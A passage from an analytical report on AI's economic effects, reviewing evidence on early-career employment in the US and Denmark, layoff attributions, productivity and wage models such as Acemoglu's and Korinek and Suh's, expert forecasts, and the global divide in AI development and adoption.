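Yet early-career employment did fall in several of the exposed Danish occupations, as it had in the US. Early-career workers made up about 8% of employment, and their share fell by about 0.6 percentage points in just over two years. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out a fall of more than a third of a point at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. About 43% of workplaces did so, which gives an upper limit for the effect of adoption on the overall share:

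0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points.

So the adoption of chatbots explains at most a quarter of the Danish decline, and possibly none of it.

This is the strongest evidence against AI as the main cause, but the method can miss AI's effects on employers that don't yet use it. For example, a bank without chatbots might stop taking on trainees because it expects to buy an AI system next year. Its early-career employment could then fall as much as at a bank that already has one, and a comparison of the two would show no difference. Humlum and Vestergaard name such hiring freezes as a possible explanation. They argue that other effects on non-users were small, partly because 99.5% of non-users said that AI had not changed their earnings. But everyone surveyed had a job in an exposed occupation in mid-2024, so the survey left out people who had failed to get one.

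The records also end in December 2024, when most of these workers had chatbots but few had agents that could finish a task on their own.

### Do institutions explain the difference between the US and Denmark?

The US and Danish studies cover different age groups and differ in method, outcome and period, so they do not support the United Nations Panel's conclusion that the evidence is "institution-dependent".

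| | US payroll study | Danish study |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | More exposed with less exposed occupations | Users with non-users of chatbots in the same occupation |
| Age group in the main result | 22 to 25 | All ages |
| Main outcome | Number of people employed | Pay and hours |
| End of data | June 2026 | December 2024 |

Much of the contrast between the two countries disappears when the same comparison is used for both. Young people's employment fell in exposed occupations in each country. The period studied also affects the contrast, because the American gap was much smaller in 2024 than it is now.

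The institutions are also less different than the Panel's argument needs. Humlum and Vestergaard describe Danish hiring and firing costs as low and similar to those in the US, and give this as a reason for studying Denmark. Within Denmark, teachers have centrally negotiated pay while software developers and marketing staff mostly negotiate their own. If pay-setting rules determined the effect of AI, these groups should differ, and the study found no systematic difference. (The estimates for single occupations are imprecise, so a modest difference could have escaped notice.)

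One difference between the American and Danish findings remains. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment in American firms that had adopted AI, mainly because those firms hired fewer juniors. Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots showed no such change. But the American study identified adopters by job adverts that mentioned generative AI skills, while the Danish study relied on workers' reports of what their employers did. A firm that recruits AI specialists has probably gone further in adopting AI than one that merely lets its staff use a chatbot. Depth of adoption could therefore explain the difference just as well as the two countries' institutions could.

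Institutions such as employment law may still matter. Meng and Chen cite French research on permanent contracts, which found that employers both hired and dismissed fewer young people in highly exposed jobs. They also cite Swedish research on whether legal protection for long-serving staff gives employers another reason to cut back on young workers. A proper test of this would apply one method to many countries with different employment laws over the same months.

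### Stronger since 2025, but still concentrated among the young

The American gap has grown since the studies that Bengio and colleagues cited in the 2026 Report, though by less than the headline figures suggest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported a relative decline of 13%, using data to July 2025, and *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) raised it to 16% with data to September. Both figures came from a model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, and the team later found that the model's results were sensitive to how the data were processed. The 19% figure uses the simpler calculation. By that calculation, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four points in eleven months.

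The lag has not clearly spread to older workers. Among people aged 26 to 30, the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged the least exposed by 4.8 points (standard error 3.3) in the sample that starts in 2018 and by 7.4 points (standard error 2.8) in the sample that starts in 2021. Some of this may reflect the same people growing older, since anyone who missed out on a first job at 23 in early 2023 was about 26 by mid-2026. Above age 30, the differences are smaller and less consistent.

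Between November 2022 and June 2026, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell in every region of the US, including by about 21% in the West and 7% in the South. It fell most in the states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the workforce. This is consistent with an effect of AI, but those states may differ in other ways, such as the number of technology firms. Young women's employment fell more than young men's on average, because more young women work in exposed jobs.

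Evidence from Britain is similar but more limited. The 2026 Report relies on one study, which found that hiring slowed at firms exposed to AI, and the Report gives neither the size of the slowdown nor a margin of error. The study compares firms by exposure, so it is open to the same objections as the American result. For example, a consultancy may have stopped recruiting graduates because its clients were spending less, not because of AI.

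### Pay

Salaries have changed much less than hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay growth between more and less exposed occupations, for young workers or anyone else. Average pay rises automatically when a firm stops hiring its lowest-paid staff, which could hide weak pay growth, so they looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new recruits. Pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs for stayers of all ages, but starting pay for young recruits had no obvious link with exposure.

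Base pay excludes bonuses, commission and company shares, which matter most in the well-paid occupations exposed to AI. If an employer cut a software developer's bonus, these figures would not show it. Salaries also adjust slowly, since few employers cut the pay of people they want to keep.

*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings rose in more exposed occupations, with little or no effect on unemployment. These findings are hard to reconcile with widespread displacement, but unemployment figures for an occupation may exclude graduates who never entered it.

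In Denmark, the one clear benefit was for chatbot users who changed occupation. Users moved into new occupations more often than non-users, particularly into IT support and office work. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for the users who moved than for other employed Danes. Chatbots may have helped them do unfamiliar work, or people in a new job may have had more reason to use one. Too few users changed occupation to raise the average pay of all users.

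A study by Hui and colleagues found that, for freelance writers on one online platform, jobs fell by 2% and monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. If the number of writers stayed the same, the average job paid about 3% less. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) describes the losses as highly statistically significant, which means they are unlikely to be due to chance.

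In another study from the 2026 Report, demand for freelance machine learning programming rose by 24%, but the programmers who got that work were probably not the writers who had lost theirs. Neither result shows whether clients moved their orders to another website, and data from four months in early 2023 are a poor guide to the effect of current models.

### AI washing and layoff counts

When a company says it laid off staff because of AI, the claim may be true, partly true or an excuse. "AI washing" can mean blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes. Managers may do this to impress investors, but some have an incentive to avoid blaming AI, because doing so can anger customers and the remaining staff.

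A count of layoffs attributed to AI relies on the reasons companies give. Suppose a company grew from 1,000 employees to 1,400 during the pandemic and now dismisses 200, citing AI. The count includes all 200. If similar companies that barely use AI dismissed 150 people each in the same year, AI probably accounts for about 50 of the 200. Working out how many layoffs AI caused requires information that press releases rarely contain, such as which tasks the 200 people did and whether software now does them.

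The number of layoffs attributed to AI can also rise because the explanation has become fashionable. If employers dismiss the same number of people every year but cite AI more often, the statistics will show a surge that never happened. Some companies also dismiss people because they expect AI to do their work later. AI is then a cause of the layoffs, though it has not yet replaced anyone, and the companies may have to rehire if the software works less well than expected.

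Layoff counts miss the drop in junior hiring, the change that payroll records show most clearly, because a firm that stops recruiting juniors has no layoffs to announce. The counts could therefore exaggerate AI's role in layoffs and still understate its effect on employment.

Payroll records are a partial check on the announcements. The rate at which people leave their jobs has fallen since 2022 at every age and level of exposure to AI, which does not fit a large wave of AI layoffs. But this rate combines dismissals with resignations, and fewer people resign when jobs are hard to find, which can hide a rise in dismissals.

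Unemployment benefit claims are a better source because they reflect actual job losses, whatever reason the company gives investors. A 2026 study of California claims by Hyman and colleagues, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI.

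## Economic models and expert forecasts

Claims about what AI will do over the next ten or twenty years rest on models and expert judgement, because payroll and tax records cover only the past. The United Nations Panel reports that the forecasts differ by a factor of ten. In the lowest forecasts, AI raises total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) by less than 1% in ten years. Middle estimates put gross domestic product (GDP) 5% to 7% higher after ten years. In the most extreme models, machines do all the work.

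Some of the gap comes from comparing different measures, because higher productivity attracts investment and so raises GDP more than total factor productivity. Most comes from different assumptions about how much work AI will take over and how much that will save.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known low estimate is Daron Acemoglu's, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It needs only the share of work that AI affects and the average saving on that work:

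share of work affected = 19.9% × 23% ≈ 4.6%

saving on that work = 27% × 57% ≈ 15.4%

productivity gain = 4.6% × 15.4% ≈ 0.7%.

Acemoglu took 19.9% as the share of tasks exposed to AI, based on ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. He assumed that employers would find it profitable to automate 23% of those tasks within ten years, a figure from research on computer vision. For the labour saving he used 27%, the average of two early trials, one in customer service (14%) and one in professional writing (40%). Labour makes up 57% of the cost of exposed tasks, so the saving in their total cost is 15.4%. So out of every €100 the economy produces, €4.60 pays for work that AI changes, and AI saves about 71 cents of that €4.60.

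The Panel cites a 0.71% gain in total factor productivity from Acemoglu's draft, while the working paper's abstract gives 0.66%. The 0.71% is the total for ten years, or about 0.07% a year, as Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) points out. Acemoglu then lowered the draft estimate to under 0.55%, because the trials covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In harder tasks, the right answer depends on context and AI has no objective measure of success to learn from.

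The multiplication is sound for small changes, but the inputs are old. The 23% comes from software that recognises images, and the trials used models from 2023 or earlier. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) replaces the 27% with a projected productivity gain of 175.1% from better models and leaves out the 23%:

19.9% × 175.1% × 57% ≈ 20%.

This result is 28 times Acemoglu's, although both use the same formula. It is too high because it treats a 175% increase in output per hour as a 175% reduction in the cost of each unit, when the actual reduction is 64%. Using 64% gives a result of about 7%, which still assumes that employers automate every exposed task within ten years.

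The formula also counts only savings on tasks people already do, so it omits any benefit from AI speeding up research or leading to new products. This is the most serious omission for anyone who expects AI to do science.

### Larger estimates for the next decade

Goldman Sachs's *Generative AI Could Raise Global GDP by 7 Percent* (2023) assumes that generative AI could take over up to a quarter of current work, compared with Acemoglu's 4.6%. The bank also projected that productivity growth could rise by 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade, which would compound to 16%, more than double the headline 7%. The figures differ because the 1.5 points are for the United States and the decade begins only once AI is in wide use.

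Other estimates fall between these two or are higher. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them, which can be converted to ten-year totals.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Total factor productivity | 0.7% |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | Productivity and GDP, by 2035 | 1.5% |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief | Total factor productivity | 2.5% to 6% |
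| Goldman Sachs | World GDP | 7% |
| Aghion and Bunel | Total factor productivity | 5% to 14% |

Aghion and Bunel started from the same ratings by Eloundou and colleagues that Acemoglu used, but their estimated gain was at least seven times his. They got the larger figure by assuming that more of the exposed tasks would be profitable to automate and that firms would adopt AI faster, not by assuming more advanced AI. Nobody has measured the share of profitable tasks or the speed of adoption for the coming decade.

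Weak productivity figures today do not settle whether AI will raise productivity later. The Panel points to the "productivity J-curve", in which a firm adopting a new technology first spends time and money on training, data and new ways of working. The hours count as input straight away, but the extra output comes later, so measured productivity can stall or dip before it rises. This is a reasonable account of earlier technologies, but it is hard to disprove in the short run because early figures would be weak whether the boom was delayed or never came.

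Tasks that AI cannot do may hold back growth for much longer. Suppose a job has ten steps of an hour each, and AI does nine of them instantly. The job still takes an hour, so output per worker can rise at most tenfold, however good the AI becomes. If AI speeds up only five steps, output can at most double. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Jones and Tonetti in which hard-to-automate tasks slow growth in this way, even when AI also does research.

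### When automation raises wages and when it ruins them

In these forecasts, AI does only part of the work. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) asked what happens to wages as the automated share of work approaches 100%. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task people can do. Their model ranks tasks by how complex they are for a machine. Machines and people can do tasks below a certain level of complexity equally well, and only people can do tasks above it. Progress in AI raises that level.

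Automation then affects wages in two ways. Machines do more of the simple tasks, so there is more for people to build on, and the remaining human work gains value. But the same number of workers now compete for fewer tasks, which lowers their pay. The first effect is stronger at the beginning and the second near the end. Labour stays scarce only while

machines per worker > automated share ÷ (1 − automated share).

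In one of the paper's examples, the economy has ten units of machinery for each unit of labour, and the tasks depend heavily on one another. The paper's equations give the following path, with output and wages set to 1 before any automation.

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | Almost 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
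| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

In this model, automation raises wages until machines can do about 82% of tasks. Wages then fall by 85% before the share reaches 91%. At that point, so few tasks are left that only people can do that some workers have to compete directly with machines, and an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. A country's wages could therefore rise for decades and still be close to a collapse.

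This example keeps the number of machines fixed. In reality, automation makes machines more profitable, so people invest in more of them, and workers become scarcer again. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the result as a race between automation and capital accumulation. If the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by a steady percentage each year, the values Korinek and Suh chose imply three outcomes.

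| Yearly fall in the share of human-only tasks | Wages in the long run |
|---|---|
| Up to 9% | Grow at twice that rate |
| Between 9% and 18% | Still grow, but more slowly the faster automation is |
| More than 18% | Collapse and stay low |

The business-as-usual scenario uses 1% a year, so wages grow by about 2% a year, much as they did in rich countries over the past century. The higher thresholds depend on illustrative values for saving and returns, so they are not reliable limits for a real economy.

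Two other scenarios assume full automation after 20 years and after five years. In the 20-year scenario, wages rise slightly, then collapse before the period ends. In the five-year scenario, the collapse takes about three years. With the paper's starting values, wages finish about 64% lower than they began, while the economy goes on to grow by 18% a year. In a fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail of tasks it cannot do. Wages also collapse in this scenario, but start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

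Scarce natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh gave a fixed input such as minerals a 10% share of output in their model, wages peaked after about ten years even at the business-as-usual pace of automation, because investment could no longer keep up.

### Is 80% a tipping point?

The Panel cites this paper for a scenario in which output rises tenfold and the labour share falls from around 60% towards zero "once automation crosses about 80% of tasks". This scenario appears to combine two of the paper's experiments. The elevenfold rise in output and the turning point just above 80% come from an example with a fixed number of machines, where the labour share starts at 100% and ends at 9%. The labour share falls from 66% towards zero in the simulations where capital accumulates.

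The 80% threshold does not apply generally. In another example, with equal amounts of machinery and labour, the limit is 50%. In the business-as-usual scenario, automation passes 80% after about 67 years and wages keep rising, because there are enough machines by then. The speed of automation relative to investment is therefore a better indicator for governments to watch than the 80% level.

### A labour share of zero without poverty

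Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a less bleak result about wages, although the labour share also goes to zero. The paper separates essential work, which growth depends on, such as producing energy or food, from work that an economy can grow without, such as crafts or hospitality. In the model, AI eventually takes over at least part of all essential work, while some of the other work may stay with people. Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

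Pay then has a ceiling. If the computing power needed to reproduce an hour of a translator's work costs €40, no employer will pay more than €40 for that hour. The economy can keep growing as people build more computers, but this limit does not rise with it. Wages become a shrinking share of a growing total income, and nearly all of that income goes to the owners of computing power.

Restrepo argues that total wages would still not fall below their level before AGI, because workers could otherwise set up a zone without AI and produce and earn as they did before. This holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Workers in such a zone would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them.

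The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, wages also never fall below their level without automation, but machines have already raised today's wages far above that level. Restrepo's guarantee is likewise that wages will not fall below their level in an economy without computing power, which does not rule out a fall from today's wages.

The effect on wages also depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, firms automate tasks gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly cut an occupation's pay, while workers whose tasks AI cannot yet do temporarily earn a wage premium.

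Restrepo's figures also suggest that the end state is distant. The chapter estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so the computers together would equal between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. The labour share would stay high until computing power had grown enormously, unless AI needs far less computing power than a brain does.

The result that labour's share of income falls to zero depends on AI being able to do all essential work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if one essential physical task can never be automated, labour can keep a fixed share of income. For example, if physical work has a weight of 30% in production, workers keep 30% of income however rich the economy becomes. Robotics may therefore matter more for the labour share than further progress in chatbots.

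### New kinds of work

The creation of new kinds of jobs in the past seems to offer a simpler reassurance. The Panel reports that about 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940, a figure from *New frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024). The study covers 1940 to 2018, so the year 1945 in the Panel's summary is a mistake.

New jobs could keep appearing for the same reasons as before. People who save money on one thing spend it on another, people have to run new technology, and higher incomes create demand for services that people couldn't afford before. As long as AI leaves some tasks to people, new occupations can form around those tasks.

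New kinds of work emerged slowly in the past, however. If they appeared at a steady rate over those 78 years, they replaced older kinds at about 1.2% a year, or 11% in a decade. That is enough to offset automation at the business-as-usual pace of 1% a year, but far too slow if AI takes over most tasks within 20 years. Autor and colleagues also found that new work has shifted since 1980, mainly to well-paid professional jobs and to a lesser extent to low-paid services. Professional work is heavily exposed to AI.

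Korinek and Suh raise a more basic objection, that new jobs only recombine old basic tasks. For example, writing instructions for chatbots was a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. An AI system that can do all of these tasks can do the new job as soon as it exists. Earlier machines could not do all the tasks in new jobs, which is why displaced workers could move into them.

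This objection is decisive only if AI can do nearly everything. Even then, a society may reserve some work for people. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, could keep wages growing after full automation becomes possible. Customers or voters would have to accept the higher cost.

### Who gets the income within a country

According to the 2025 Report, the labour share of income has fallen by about six percentage points since 1980. If workers originally received 66% of income, a fall of that size leaves total wages 9% lower than they would otherwise be. Economists attribute the decline partly to automation, but also to trade, weaker unions and the growth of dominant companies. The decline began long before generative AI, and it shows that workers' share of income can fall for decades without mass unemployment.

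The 2025 Report added that a tenth of earners typically receive most capital income, so a rise in the capital share widens the gap between households even if wages don't change. For example, a nurse with a pension fund receives a little capital income, but one who rents and has no savings receives none.

Wage gaps may also widen. The 2025 Report cites an International Monetary Fund simulation in which the gap between high-income and low-income occupations grows by 10%, so that a gap of €30,000 would become €33,000. The gap grows because well-paid people more often have jobs in which the Fund expects AI to assist them. Trials in which AI helps weaker colleagues catch up do not contradict this, since they compare people within one occupation. But the result depends on the Fund correctly identifying which jobs AI will assist. If AI starts to replace lawyers and doctors instead, the gap could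 narrow as high earners' wages fall.

Korinek and Suh find an even more uneven long-run pattern when workers have different skills. A shrinking group of "superstars", whose work AI cannot yet do, earns more and more, while automation devalues the work of most others. Average pay could then rise while most people's pay fell.

### What experts expect

Karger and colleagues asked five groups about the US economy: academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, members of the public, and people with a proven record of accurate forecasting. The typical respondent in each group expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in standard medium-term forecasts. All five groups expected substantial progress in AI by 2030.

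The survey also asked what would happen in a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Research that took years would take months or days, AI would outperform all freelance software engineers and paralegals, and robots could help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) lists the economists' forecasts for this scenario.

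| US economy, rapid scenario | 2025 | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Growth in total factor productivity per year | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Adults in work or looking for it | 62.6% | 59% | 55% |
| Unemployment rate | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |

These changes are large, but far smaller than 18% growth and a collapse in wages. AI accounts for only about half of the fall in labour force participation, or some 10 million jobs, and an ageing population explains much of the rest. AI experts expected growth of 5.3% a year by 2050, faster than economists expected, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

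Individual forecasts vary widely around the medians. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that economists' forecasts for US labor force participation in 2050 ran from 45.5% at the tenth percentile to 61% at the ninetieth. At 45.5%, most American adults would neither have a job nor be looking for one.

Differences between scenarios for AI progress accounted for only 5.2% of the variation in experts' economic forecasts, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Experts who assumed the same AI progress still disagreed about the economy. Their dispute is largely about adoption, bottlenecks and demand, so better forecasts of AI's abilities would do little to settle it.

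The Panel's main text misreports the survey's median forecast of 1.2% a year by 2030 as AI's contribution to total factor productivity. The footnote correctly calls it total factor productivity growth, since Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts of growth from all sources. Growth was already about 1% in 2025, so the experts expected an increase of roughly 0.2 percentage points, not all of which would necessarily come from AI. The error makes the experts' estimate of AI's contribution look 17 times as large as Acemoglu's, when the ratio is closer to three.

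### Views in mid-2026

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a short statement called "We Must Act Now". Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). "We Must Act Now" warns that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" (quoted in Newsday) and could transform the economy on an unprecedented scale. It calls for research and for institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

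The 200 economists signed a statement about what may happen, so their signatures do not show that they expect mass unemployment. Korinek told Lichtenberg (2026), "We are driving in the fog." Lichtenberg also reports that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed. According to MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026), so did the co-directors of a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a position Acemoglu has held. Someone can expect a gain of under 1% and still want governments to prepare for something much bigger.

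A month before the statement, the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists about AI's net effect on jobs. Eight expected no change, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

The economy itself does not yet decide between them. The United Nations Panel calls the early evidence on productivity mixed.

Forecasts of when AI could do all work also differ widely. Korinek and Suh based their five-year and 20-year scenarios on a May 2023 estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, that AGI might arrive within 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. Wages collapse in both scenarios. Karger and colleagues also cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if somebody builds AI that can broadly replace human labour.

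### How much of "if AI surpasses people" has come true

The 2026 Report's warning about wages depends on AI surpassing people at nearly all tasks. Since that report came out in February, AI has surpassed people in at least one demanding field, finding security flaws in software. In tests that the United Nations Panel describes, new AI models found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers within a few weeks. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Security fixes in the Firefox web browser rose from between 20 and 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026.

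"Nearly all" is a much higher standard. In the models, wages depend on how many tasks AI can do, and finding software flaws is only a small part of all work. Physical work and reliability also count, and the Panel still lists both among AI's limitations. If an AI system handles 90% of a translator's texts correctly, an employer who needs a person to find the other 10% has not automated the job.

Recent progress is still a good reason to give the severe scenarios more weight than experts did at the start of the year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% probability. If they raised that to 50% and kept their other views, their forecast for long-run GDP growth would rise only from 2.5% to about 2.9% a year. To expect anything like the growth or the wage collapse in the AGI models, they would also have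 to change their views on how such AI would affect the economy.

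## Comparisons between countries and the global AI divide

The size of the AI divide depends on the measure. The United States produced more notable AI models in 2025 than all other countries combined, but in early 2026 it ranked 21st in the share of working-age people who use AI.

The assessments cover different parts of the divide. The Interim and 2025 Reports deal mainly with who develops AI. The labour section of the 2026 Report compares how many people use AI in each country. The Preliminary Report argues that access matters less than the capacity to influence how AI develops.

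### Who develops AI

The United Nations Panel measures development by the number of models and the amount of computing power. In the table below, a cluster is a large group of linked chips that companies use to train or run AI.

| 2025 | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models | 59 | 35 | 13 |
| Share of those models | 55% | 33% | 12% |
| Share of computing power in the 500 largest known clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |

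The American share of models has hardly changed since 2023, when Bengio's team put it at 56%. "Rest of the world" includes Germany, Japan and South Korea as well as Malawi, so these figures show the gap between two countries and everyone else but give little information about the gap between rich and poor countries.

Both counts have limitations. The model count depends on a judgement about which models are notable, and it gives each of them equal weight. A small model that translates Tigrinya well could be more useful to a clinic in Eritrea than any of the 59 American models, but it would probably not qualify. The cluster figures cover only clusters that researchers know about, and they record where the machines are, not who controls them. If an American company builds a data centre in Kenya, Kenya's share rises even if only the company's own customers can use the machines.

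The 2025 Report attributed the gap mainly to the price of computing power. In November 2024 a top AI chip cost $20,000 to $30,000, and training a leading model typically took thousands or tens of thousands of them. At $25,000 each, 10,000 chips cost $250 million, excluding buildings and electricity. The cost of training the most advanced models had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years, and the report projected that it could exceed $1 billion by 2027.

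Skilled AI workers tend to move to the countries that have the computing power. Students and researchers from elsewhere often depend on American or Chinese institutions to advance their careers, so a country can pay for people's education and then lose them when they graduate. India is a partial exception. Its concentration of skilled AI workers grew by 263% between 2016 and the 2025 Report, though that figure does not show how large the concentration was in 2016.

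The 2025 Report said that attempts to close the gap "have not been successful". Technology companies had paid for training programmes across Africa, Asia and Latin America, but Bengio's team found no evidence that these led to significant AI models. The team also could not tell whether new data centres in poorer countries would attract experts or go unused for lack of them.

### Who uses AI

AI adoption ranges from over 50% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore to under 10% in many poorer countries, according to Bengio and colleagues. Their figures come from *Measuring AI Diffusion*, in which Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft estimated AI use in 147 economies.

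The researchers started with anonymous usage records from Microsoft's products, mostly on Windows computers. They adjusted for people who have no computer, use another operating system or reach AI through a phone. The phone adjustment matters most in poor countries, and it depends on an assumption that the researchers can't check against the usage records. Suppose a fifth of adults in a country own a computer and 40% of those owners use AI, so that 8% of adults use AI on a computer. If the researchers assume one phone-only user for every computer user, they estimate that 16% of adults use AI. If they assume one for every two, the estimate is 12%.

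Anyone who used a generative AI product at least once during the period counts as a user, so the measure shows how widely AI has spread but not how much work people do with it. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that the estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, where Microsoft's coverage is limited.

Surveys of workers can give much higher figures for AI use. The 2025 Report cites a survey of more than 15,000 workers in 16 countries, in which 55% used generative AI at work at least once a week. Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of working-age people worldwide used it in late 2025. The survey left out people without jobs and covered only 16 countries.

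The latest figures come from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) and *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026). Both reports divide countries into a Global North and a Global South, roughly richer and poorer countries.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
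| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |

Microsoft wrote that adoption in the North "grew nearly twice as fast" during 2025. This is true in percentage points, with a rise of 1.8 in the North and 1.0 in the South. Relative to their starting levels, however, the two groups grew at almost the same rate, 7.9% and 7.6%. The North pulled slightly ahead by this measure only in early 2026. The gap is widening, but so far mostly because the two groups are growing at similar rates from unequal starting points.

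Income explains much of the difference in AI adoption between countries. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, adoption drops sharply in countries where output per person is below $20,000, and nearly four billion people lack the basics for using AI, such as electricity, an internet connection or a computer. Language also matters. Malawi and Laos have lower adoption than expected from their income and internet access, and most people there speak languages with little digital text for training AI.

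The language barrier may be the easiest to lower. South Korea, Thailand and Japan made the largest gains in early 2026, which Microsoft attributes partly to models getting better at Asian languages. However, two of the three are rich, and all three have far more digital text than Malawi.

### Who can shape it

The Panel breaks capacity into infrastructure, talent and governance. A country needs machines and electricity, people who can build and test AI systems, and officials who understand the technology well enough to regulate it.

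The Panel takes its main figures on governance from the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. UNCTAD found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major international discussions on AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

These are weak measures of influence, because a government can attend every meeting without changing anything or publish a strategy without ever funding it. The Panel finds that most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff they need, so the lack of capacity extends well beyond poor countries.

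Still, the Panel gives good reasons to consider more than access to AI. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English, and their safeguards may not fit local habits. A filter designed around American bank fraud could miss a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language. A country with its own testers could find that weakness without having to rely on the supplier that sells it access.

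Local development can also produce a better tool. The Panel cites an AI assistant in one country's national health app that sorted patients correctly 93% of the time, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product. One comparison proves little about other countries, but it shows how much "local fit" can matter.

### How AI could widen income gaps

The simplest argument that AI could widen income gaps between countries is that companies in rich countries can use it sooner, because those countries have more office work that AI can assist, better networks and more trained staff. If productivity rises there first, incomes diverge until poorer countries catch up, which may not happen if the technology keeps improving.

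Investment could also widen the gap. The 2025 Report argued that if companies in rich countries use the most advanced automation, returns on capital rise there and attract investment that might otherwise have gone into a factory or an office in a poorer country.

The most specific danger is the loss of offshored work, because some countries have grown by selling cheap services abroad. Suppose answering a customer's question costs a company $6 in Ohio and $2 in Manila, so it contracts the work to Manila. If an AI system can answer for $0.50, the company saves another $1.50 per question by ending the contract, and low wages no longer keep the job in Manila. The payment for the AI system probably goes to an American supplier.

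This happens only if AI replaces the agent. If it makes every agent 15% faster, as in the customer support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, an answer costs about $5.22 in Ohio and $1.74 in Manila, and the work stays where it is.

The assessments offer little evidence on which case is more common. According to a study cited in the 2025 Report, countries with many jobs in outsourced customer service, copywriting and online gig work are most at risk. The 2026 Report bases its claim that AI could reduce offshoring on a 2023 paper about automation bringing production back to rich countries. That paper came out before most companies had much experience with chatbots. The danger is plausible, but nobody has yet shown how large it is, and neither edition reports how many support jobs have left poorer countries because of AI.

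### The IMF estimate

Bengio and colleagues also cite an estimate that AI's overall impact on growth in advanced economies "could be more than twice" that in low-income countries. It comes from *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025).

The paper first assumes how much AI will raise productivity in the United States over ten years: 1.5% in a low case and 4.3% in a high one. It then scales that gain for every other region:

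gain in region = US gain × (preparedness × exposure in region) ÷ (preparedness × exposure in the US) × access.

Exposure is the share of workers in occupations that the IMF classifies as highly exposed. Preparedness is an IMF index that combines digital infrastructure, skills and labour policies, innovation, and regulation. Access equals 1 if a region can get all the AI technology it wants.

In low-income countries, preparedness is 0.35 and exposure in services that countries rarely trade, such as schools, hospitals and shops, is 0.47, which multiply to 0.16. In the US, the values are 0.77 and 0.67, which multiply to 0.52. Productivity in these services therefore rises only about 32% as much in low-income countries as in the US.

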